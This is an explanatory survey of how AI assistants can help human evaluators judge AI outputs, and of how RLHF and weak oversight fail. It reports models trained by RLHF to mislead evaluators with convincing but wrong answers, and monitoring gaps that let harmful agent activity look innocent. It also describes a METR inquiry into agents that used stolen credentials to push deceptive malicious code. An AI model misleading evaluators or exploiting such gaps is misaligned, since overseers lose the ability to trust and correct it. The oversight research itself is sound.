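# How an AI assistant can help a human evaluator: summaries, evidence, decomposition and directed attention

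## Direct pairwise rating and four ways to help the evaluator

AI developers rely on human evaluators to judge their systems' outputs. Developers use these judgments to train models, rank them against other models in tests, and catch bad behaviour once the models are in use. The standard method is direct pairwise rating, in which an evaluator reads two outputs without help and picks the better one.

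The method has lasted because it is quick and people are fairly good at it. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed legal documents that one AI model had written to three different standards. When the lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time and took a median of 1.9 minutes. When they scored documents one at a time against an expert's checklist, the document written to the higher standard got the better score only 54.2% of the time, and scoring each document took 4.7 minutes.

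Direct rating becomes less reliable when the evaluator lacks the time and knowledge to check the outputs. In an invented example, two AI systems each write a forty-page report on the same trial of a blood-pressure drug. Report A is clear and well organised, but it gives the daily dose as 50 mg when the trial's protocol specifies 5 mg. Report B is repetitive and clumsy, but its dose is right. The tenfold dosing error matters more than the quality of the prose, so the reference label (the answer counted as correct when scoring the evaluator's accuracy) is Report B. An evaluator with half an hour and no copy of the protocol may well choose Report A.

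A second AI system, the assistant, could help this person. Knowing what happens when the person chooses wrongly makes it easier to judge how useful that help would be.

### From a choice to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a program that gives any output a single number, its reward. The developers then train the main system to produce outputs with high rewards. The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

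P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two outputs. The probability depends only on the difference between them, and equal rewards give a probability of one half. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's observed choices most probable. For a single pair, rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 70% of evaluators prefer Report A, which has the wrong dose, its reward is higher than Report B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

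The data record the evaluator's choice but not the reason for it, so a vote from someone who never noticed the dose counts as much as one from someone who checked it. A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, so a single mistake has little effect, but a consistent pattern of mistakes matters. If polished reports with buried errors keep beating plain, accurate ones, the model learns to reward polish and penalizes the errors too little.

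Training then widens the gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF that maximises reward while penalising drift from the original model. The trained model's probability of giving an output is then the original probability multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose a model starts out writing reports like A and reports like B equally often. With the reward gap of 0.85, β = 1 makes 70% of its reports A-like, the same share as among the evaluators' votes. At β = 3 the share is 93%.

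Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but their theorem covers any trait that goes along with high reward. Under the same formula, the damage is limited when the trait starts out rare. If only one report in a hundred was A-like to begin with, β = 3 would bring the share to about 11%, so evaluators' blind spots matter most where the model's behaviour is still mixed.

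Adding evaluators can help if they make different mistakes. If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. But voting makes things worse when good prose pulls everyone the same way and nobody has the protocol. If each evaluator has a 70% chance of wrongly choosing Report A, a majority of three chooses it 78% of the time. More generally, according to Yang and colleagues, pooled choices converge on the right order when evaluators lean the right way on average and judge independently enough.

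Taking the majority answer from a group of real evaluators improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of single sentences from an AI model's responses, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent evaluators, each with a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, would have reached about 90%. The most likely reason for the gap is that evaluators tended to get the same hard sentences wrong.

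### How polish and length mislead evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the whole loop in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. In the first task, 35 evaluators saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. In the second, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

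Training made the models more convincing and barely more correct. On the reading task, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points when the reward model came from public pairwise votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and by 6.0 points when it came from judgments of similar question-and-answer arguments. On programming it rose by 14.3 points. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose much further:

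| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public pairwise votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' comments help to explain why. On the reading task, the original model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. The trained model argued consistently, and people found its invented or selectively quoted evidence more persuasive. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a handful of tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not putting in less effort.

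Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and gave evaluators little time. The evaluators also judged whether a single output was right or wrong rather than choosing between two, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment. As a control, the researchers also rewarded models for actual correctness. Those models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which makes the result more persuasive because it points to the flawed reward as the cause.

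*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding, though its raters were AI systems rather than people. The study examined an open model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems at different stages of its training, focusing on those the raters had accepted without seeing any working. When shown the model's working, the raters caught 71.7% of these wrong answers before the model was trained on preferences and 60.2% after.

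Yang and colleagues tested how length, the easiest surface feature to measure, affects lawyers' judgments. In their original comparisons, the better document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a lawyer could have scored almost perfectly by always picking the longer document. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker document until it was longer than the better one, and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. The lawyers chose the better document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% originally and below the 50% expected by chance.

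It is hard to say how much of that is bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker document in other ways. Yang and colleagues fit a simple model which assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance, with a wide margin of error.

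Citations can work the same way. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 public votes between answers from AI systems that search the web, and added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, so one unit of normalised length difference raises an even chance of winning to about 58%. For about 800 conversations, they also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters appear to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. These are correlations in votes that people cast on their own questions, so they cannot show that the citations caused the preference.

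Other groups of evaluators do better. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found a length coefficient of only 0.141 and a clear preference for citations that support the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people marked down answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list, although a difference in length still shifted the win rate by 21.4%. Anyone who looks can see a mismatched reference list, but the dose in Report A is harder to check because "50 mg" looks as normal on the page as "5 mg".

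Warnings are of limited help for the same reason. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instructs annotators comparing long AI-written reports not to assume that a longer report is better, and not to be swayed by headings and bold text. The project also shuffles the order of the two reports and hides which system wrote each. These precautions are sensible, but they would not help the evaluator find out what is in the protocol.

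Using an AI rater instead doesn't remove the problem either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI raters favoured longer responses more than people did, by an average of 4.7 percentage points. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI raters preferred the sycophantic version of a response roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### What each form of help changes

An assistant can change the evaluator's task in four ways. For the two drug-trial reports, they would look like this:

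- **Summaries.** The assistant condenses each forty-page report to a page, and the evaluator compares the two pages.
- **Evidence.** The assistant finds the sentence in the protocol that gives the dose as 5 mg and sets it beside the matching claim in each report.
- **Decomposition.** The assistant splits the choice into subtasks, smaller questions whose answers contribute to the whole judgment, such as whether each report's dose matches the protocol.
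- **Directed attention.** The assistant marks the dosing paragraph in Report A as worth a closer look, perhaps with a critique, a written statement of what is wrong with it.

| Form | What the evaluator reads | What the evaluator decides | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pairwise rating | Both reports | Which report is better | Their own reading and knowledge |
| Summaries | Two short summaries | Which report is better, going by the summaries | That the summaries kept what matters, including the reports' mistakes |
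| Evidence | The reports, with passages from the trial's documents | Whether the passages bear out the claims, then which report is better | That the passages are genuine and that the assistant left out nothing important |
| Decomposition | Each subtask, with the material it needs | The answer to each subtask, and sometimes the overall choice | That the subtasks cover everything important and that the answers add up correctly |
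| Directed attention | The marked passages, and as much of the rest as time allows | Whether each marked passage is really flawed, and how much that matters | That the unmarked parts hide nothing worse |

In every row below the first, the evaluator relies less on their own reading and more on a choice the assistant made. For example, a summary that silently corrected Report A's "50 mg" to "5 mg" would describe the trial more accurately but misrepresent Report A, hiding the one error that should decide the comparison.

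The four forms are a working classification, and real tools combine them. The fact-checking assistant of Jain and colleagues splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes what it finds, reasons about each claim and then rates it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests two designs. One gives people AI guidance, including the model's reasoning, before they answer. The other divides a question into subtasks and gives people those on which the model has low confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, adapt the second design so that the model fills in the subtasks on which it has high confidence and the evaluator can edit its answers. Although this design is a form of decomposition, on one set of factual questions about different cultures the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the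 evaluator started, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

The assistant's verdict, meaning its own conclusion on the question the evaluator has to decide, is a fifth ingredient that often accompanies the other four. "The protocol gives 5 mg" is evidence, while "Report B is better" is a verdict. Many interfaces show both together, so a gain or loss that looks like the effect of evidence may come from the verdict. Jain and colleagues could separate the two effects because their assistant's output had separate layers for search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and they showed different layers to different groups of people. Bridgers (2024), in an earlier talk on the project, *Scalable Oversight*, treated the display of verdicts as an open design choice and noted that a more helpful presentation might also be more leading.

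### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An evaluator can rely on an assistant too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. For example, the assistant might misread the protocol and mark Report B's correct dose as an error, leading an evaluator who would otherwise have chosen B to choose A. Under-reliance means failing to benefit from the assistant when it is right, as when the assistant correctly marks the dose in Report A as an error and the evaluator dismisses it as trivial.

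Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by taking the items where the assistant's verdict was wrong and comparing the accuracy of people who had its help with that of people who worked alone. They measure under-reliance by counting how often assisted people still answered wrongly when the verdict was right. They acknowledge that sorting items by the assistant's final verdict has a weakness, because an assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. An evaluator who sees only that evidence may benefit from it, even on an item that counts as one of the assistant's failures.

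Evaluators' accuracy should be reported separately for the items the assistant gets right and the items it gets wrong, because an average can hide a large loss on the second group. Suppose the assistant is right on 800 of 1,000 items, and evaluators working alone are right on 70% of each group. With the assistant's help, they reach 80% on the 800 items it gets right but drop to 30% on the 200 it gets wrong. They still get 700 items right overall (640 + 60), but their correct answers on those 200 items fall from 140 to 60.

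Shi and colleagues call the two figures q1 (human accuracy where the model is correct) and q0 (human accuracy where it is wrong). Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model is correct, so the better the model, the less q0 counts. The invented numbers are plausible. With one kind of assistance in their study, overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point while q0 fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

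Zhu and colleagues make the same point with an evaluator who accepts every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, this evaluator scores 90% without reading any of the answers. Their own measure gives the wrong answers as a group the same weight as the right ones, so the same evaluator scores 50%, no better than guessing.

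## Summarising what the evaluator would have to read

The simplest help for an evaluator who is short of time is a shorter text. When the material is too long for a model to condense in one pass, or when someone will want to check how the summary came about, the usual technique is recursive summarisation. The model summarises the material in parts, then summarises its own summaries. For Report A, the polished report with the wrong dose, the procedure could run as follows:

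1. The assistant splits the report into its forty pages.
2. It condenses each page into a short paragraph.
3. It takes the paragraphs five at a time and condenses each group, which gives eight section summaries.
4. It condenses the eight section summaries into the single page that the evaluator reads.

An evaluator who doubts a sentence on that page can look for its basis in the section summaries, then in the paragraphs, then on the original page. Each check compares a short text with the text one level below, so the evaluator can test one claim without reading all forty pages. Unlike decomposition, this method splits the text rather than the judgment, so the evaluator still decides in one go which report is better.

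### What OpenAI's labellers saw

The method comes from OpenAI's work on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books averaging over 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in batches of 10 to 13 and repeated the process until one summary remained, usually after four rounds. For context, the model also read its own summaries of earlier parts of the book.

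Labellers supplied training data for one step at a time. At the bottom level, a labeller saw a passage of the novel. Higher up, the labeller saw a series of summaries, usually written by the model. The labeller then either wrote a summary of this text or chose the better of two model-written summaries, based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Comparing summaries was still direct pairwise rating, but the texts were short enough to read in minutes. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long in total as one of the small tasks.

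This saving made errors harder to catch, because Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against its immediate input, not against the book. A mistake low in the tree therefore becomes the standard of accuracy for the level above. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up would have to mark "hand in marriage" as accurate. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, and thought this might have limited the build-up of errors. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could not read enough text at once.

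To test the finished summaries, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were clearly worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

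The project showed that people can train a model on a task they would rarely have time to evaluate directly. It did not compare the decisions of people who had only the summaries with those of people who had read the book, so it does not show whether summaries make an evaluator more or less accurate.

### How a detail gets lost

Suppose that each round of summarising keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, independently of the other rounds. The detail then survives three rounds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and four rounds, as in the book experiment, with probability of about 0.66. For the detail to survive three rounds with probability 0.95, each round would have to keep it with probability of about 0.98.

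An evaluator without the protocol can catch the dosing error only if both summaries include the dose, because nothing about "50 mg" looks wrong until it is compared with the 5 mg that Report B gives for the same trial. If each summary includes its dose with probability 0.73, both do with probability 0.53. In those cases the summaries help by putting side by side two numbers that were buried in eighty pages. In the other 47% of cases the evaluator sees no contradiction. Report A loses the advantage of its better prose, since the assistant wrote both summaries, but the evaluator also has no reason to favour Report B.

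Real losses are less uniform than this. Summarisers keep what looks important, so a headline result may survive every round while a dose in a methods paragraph is dropped in the first. Repetition helps only up to a point. If the dose appears on three pages of the same section, at least one of the three paragraphs will almost certainly mention it, but the two later rounds still reduce its chance of surviving to 0.81.

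Wu and colleagues also checked how much their summaries retained. They looked in the final summaries for answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts. Ten questions had a correct answer there, and another 12 had a partial answer or one that a reader could infer. When the researchers included the question in the instructions at every step, 29 had a correct answer and 8 had a partial or inferable one. Many of the questions belonged to a different text, which lowers both sets of figures. An assistant told to keep every dose would probably keep this one, but someone has to think beforehand to ask for doses.

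Repeated summarising can also make errors worse. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tries to limit this by adding passages from the original at each level, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. On court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, the versions with source passages beat plain recursive summarising on almost every measure. The version that most often scored best used key sentences from the source as supporting evidence for the summaries. All the measures were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human reader would be better informed.

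### Omissions, distortions and unsupported additions

A summary can mislead an evaluator about Report A in three ways, and linking each claim to its source exposes some of them better than others.

| Error | Example in a summary of Report A | What a link to the source reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the dose | Nothing, because there is no claim to click on |
| Distortion | "Patients took 5 mg a day" | The report's "50 mg", next to the summary's "5 mg" |
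| Unsupported addition | "The dose followed the protocol", which the report never states | No matching passage, or one that doesn't support the claim |

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* uses much the same three categories to check AI summaries of medical consultations. Omission may well be the most common error. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Readers notice a strange claim more easily than a missing one, so the comments probably understate the omissions. One summary also contained a serious distortion, describing the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded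 as "moderate".

When the text under review is an AI output, a summary can distort it by correcting its errors. Wu and colleagues gave their model a copy of *Harry Potter* in which they had renamed many of the characters. The model still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort, although the altered text used another name for him. A summariser could similarly replace Report A's "50 mg" with the drug's usual dose.

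*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) measured how much it helps readers to have links from an AI summary to its source. Participants, mostly members of a patient advisory council, answered questions about medical notes with an AI summary and the full note side by side. In half the tasks, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained a real error made by GPT-4, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. When experts had verified the summary beforehand, it rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

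The 12.5% is notable because these people had the whole note in front of them, typically about 300 words, and most still answered wrongly when the summary was faulty. The researchers had designed the questions to be tricky, and 20 participants gave only about 40 answers per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. Because everyone had a summary, the experiment measures the effect of adding links to it, and can't show whether having a summary is better than having the source alone.

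Links can also be wrong. When medical experts checked 159 of them, 129 were completely correct, 18 slightly misrepresented the source and 12 were incorrect. To show omissions, the interface has a reverse view that marks every passage in the note that has a counterpart in the summary, so the unmarked passages are the ones left out. This is useful for a short note, but less so for a forty-page report condensed to one page, because most of the text would be unmarked.

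Checking everything in a summary defeats the purpose of having one. Physicians needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words and its links, far longer than it takes to read a 300-word note. Evaluators therefore have to check selectively. Tracing one doubtful claim from the final page of Report A's summary back to the original takes three comparisons. Finding an omission by chance is much harder. An evaluator who compares five of the forty page summaries with their pages has a one-in-eight chance of including the page with the dose. Random checks can show whether a summariser is generally reliable, but they will usually miss a single decisive error.

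### A toy test with models in the evaluator's place

A toy experiment from 2026 measured how much a summary helps a weak evaluator, using AI models in place of people. The researchers generated 48 artificial languages with grammar rules from a catalogue of real ones. A strong model studied 100 translated phrases in a language and summarised its grammar within a fixed length. A much weaker model then used the summary to translate new phrases, or to decide whether a proposed translation was correct. Every model also had a glossary. Half the proposed translations were correct and each of the others broke one grammar rule, so guessing would score 50%.

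The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged 51% of the translations correctly with the glossary alone and 64% with a summary. The same summary did not improve its own translations, so a reader who can't do a task may still become somewhat better at checking it. A stronger model, Gemma-3-12B, reached 77%, and a summary helped it more than all 100 examples or the complete rulebook.

The best length depended on the task. When Gemma checked translations, its accuracy rose with the length of the summary and levelled off at about 300 tokens. When it produced translations, its accuracy peaked at 150 to 200 tokens and then fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, probably because longer summaries contained the same rules in more words. A model that translated well did not always write a good summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly when it had the examples, but its best summary helped Gemma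 only about as much as 15 examples, while the best summary from Claude Opus 4.8 helped as much as all 100.

The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples, so that the evidence conflicted. Opus 4.8 often left out the word-order rule, whereas Sonnet 4.6 kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong. Leaving out a doubtful rule is better than stating a false one, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that the examples conflicted. A sentence reporting the conflict would be more useful to an evaluator than either an omission or a false rule.

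Besides using models as judges, the experiment differs from the drug-trial case because it summarised the background knowledge needed for checking, while the judge saw the full translation. The equivalent would be a one-page digest of the trial's protocol, which the evaluator reads beside the complete reports. That could work well, because the evaluator could still find the wrong dose in the reports. The experiment gives much weaker support for summarising the reports themselves. The researchers also assumed that the summariser was not trying to deceive its reader.

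### Reading the records of AI agents

Summaries are already used to monitor AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps and leave a transcript of their actions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. One model call condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Another combines many of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on what that user is doing. An evaluator needs this wider view to tell whether a request to click a button on a website might be a software test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers.

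Summaries suit this case because a fraud that involves hundreds of clicks stays visible even if the summaries omit some of them. A single dangerous request could be missed entirely if a summary left it out. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm.

The reports on a user's overall activity are harder to assess. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of the rest. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice. But a reviewer who sees nothing wrong in a report has no reason to open the interactions, so this procedure would rarely reveal harmful use that the report made look innocent.

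*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that replaces the prose summary with a timeline. AI models label what the agent was doing at each step, and the tool shows these labels beside recorded facts such as token use and messages from the human operator. Every label links to its place in the transcript. The paper demonstrates the tool on one agent's attempt at a machine-learning research project, which generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them by sub-agents that the main agent had delegated work to.

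The timeline can also show which activities are rare or missing. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have done little of this, or the labelling may have missed it, since each output could have only one main label. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave the same research-activity label each time for 81.7% of them. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this agreement shows the labels are repeatable but not whether they are right, because a model can make the same mistake five times. They did not test whether human evaluators reach better conclusions with the tool.

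In August 2026, METR investigated AI agents at OpenAI that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had six days on site, too little time to read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with trees of sub-agents below them.

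The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. Their reports were often hard to follow and didn't bring out the most important findings. Excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context, so spot checks were slow, and the investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice either error for some time.

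A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader, using the same model, to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern. The second opinion was of little use here, much as a majority vote is of little use when evaluators tend to miss the same things.

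METR could not rule out deliberate deception either, because some of the agents in the incident were running the same model. It judged that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) studied the problem by testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts, and found that false alarms were a further difficulty.

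### Tests with human readers

There is very little controlled evidence on whether summaries make people more accurate. The closest comparison comes from medicine. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients the physicians had only the full record, and for others they also had an AI summary that cited the original notes.

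Accuracy was 86.7% with a summary and 88.1% without, and the physicians spent an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with eight physicians the study could have missed an accuracy gap of a few percentage points in either direction. When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of all questions but only 51.7% of questions about diuretic doses. They seem to have been more careful with the kind of detail that distinguishes Report A from Report B.

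Verma and colleagues asked physicians about facts in a patient's record. The physicians did not have to find mistakes in an AI system's work, which is harder and is what an evaluator must do. Their ratings of the summaries give some reason for concern about that task, since they found 89.7% comprehensive but only 62.1% good at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people looking for mistakes in the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In a first study with 12 participants, one participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study with 12 participants, people found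 errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident with it that the agent was right. The final study compared two ways of presenting the agent's work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a summary, and the sample was tiny.

Other experiments measure opinions. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people searched the literature with and without AI summaries. Workload, satisfaction and confidence were slightly better with the summaries, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues gave 2,004 people mock search results on disputed public issues, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. A mistaken summary could sway an evaluator in the same way.

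Reading order may also matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, gave 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products in different orders. Whichever they read first influenced their opinion more. Reviews read afterwards could still change a first impression, but summaries could not, and participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Choosing a product is very different from checking a drug-trial report, but the result suggests that evaluators could take the quick precaution of reading a few randomly chosen pages of the original before they open the summary.

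## Supplying evidence the evaluator can check

From a good summary, the evaluator can learn what is in Report A, but not whether the dose given there is right. An assistant can help the evaluator check the dose by quoting the trial's protocol as evidence.

Without help, an evaluator who comes across "50 mg" must either remember the right dose or work out what to search for, open several documents and recognise the line that matters. With the quotation in view, they only have to decide whether it supports the claim, which takes no expertise when the quotation has 5 where the claim has 50.

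Other claims take more thought to check. Jain and colleagues illustrate their fact-checking assistant with the claim that strawberries supply a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. Neither quotation states the claim, so the evaluator has to compare the two amounts and decide how much counts as significant.

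### WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow

AI developers first used this kind of evidence to get better training data. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and copy extracts from the current page. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on its extracts. Labellers saw two answers to the same question, each with its own references, and chose the better one. They were told to prefer answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references.

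Labellers still compared pairs of answers directly, but the answers came with evidence. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write clear instructions for judging support, so labellers should agree more often. Without references, each labeller would have had to research the question on their own.

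In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind model whose output was restricted so that anything it presented as a quotation matched the source word for word. Raters saw a question and two answers, each split into a claim and a supporting quotation. They judged separately whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. A claim counted as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole claim was true.

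Raters who were asked whether the evidence supported an answer paid close attention to it. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to factual questions with evidence of varying quality. Raters judged 83.5% of the answers both plausible and supported when the evidence was a paragraph that a human annotator had selected. This fell to 51.3% when the evidence was the sentence worded most like the question and answer, and to 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same article. The public voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, but nobody had asked them whether the citations supported the text.

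Later in 2022, DeepMind applied the practice to dialogue with Sparrow. Raters saw search evidence beside the system's factual statements while they chose between replies. The WebGPT and GopherCite evaluations measured the quality of the models' answers, but did not test whether the same people would have judged less accurately without the evidence.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran such a test. They trained their assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on fact-checks written by people. For each claim in a sentence, the assistant searches the web for supporting and contradicting material until it has enough. It then selects the most relevant quotations, and a program confirms that each one appears word for word in the search results. The assistant cites these quotations to explain its verdict on each claim, and it rates the sentence as accurate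 only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran this procedure 50 times for each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

The test set contained 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority answer was the reference label. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the ones a routing rule would leave to people. The assistant's verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

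Ten separate groups of online workers rated these sentences. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw different parts of its output. Everyone, including the unaided group, could search the web for evidence.

Unaided evaluators were right 67.3% of the time, and those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the statistical analysis and fits the breakdown below.) In the table, "no clear change" means the difference from unaided evaluators was not statistically significant.

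| What evaluators saw | Overall accuracy | Where the verdict was right | Where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
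| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two groups) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

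Quotations with search results were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped where the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further, to 86%, on sentences where the assistant was right, but lowered it where the assistant was wrong. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies roughly 45% on the sentences where the assistant was wrong, far below the 61.5% that people managed alone. Accuracy fell on these sentences even though the interface warned evaluators in several places that the assistant could be misleading.

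The group with two opposing cases saw one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Seeing both seems to have made little difference to their judgments. Jain and colleagues had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. The two outputs together were also twice as long as the next longest form of help, so many evaluators may have given up reading.

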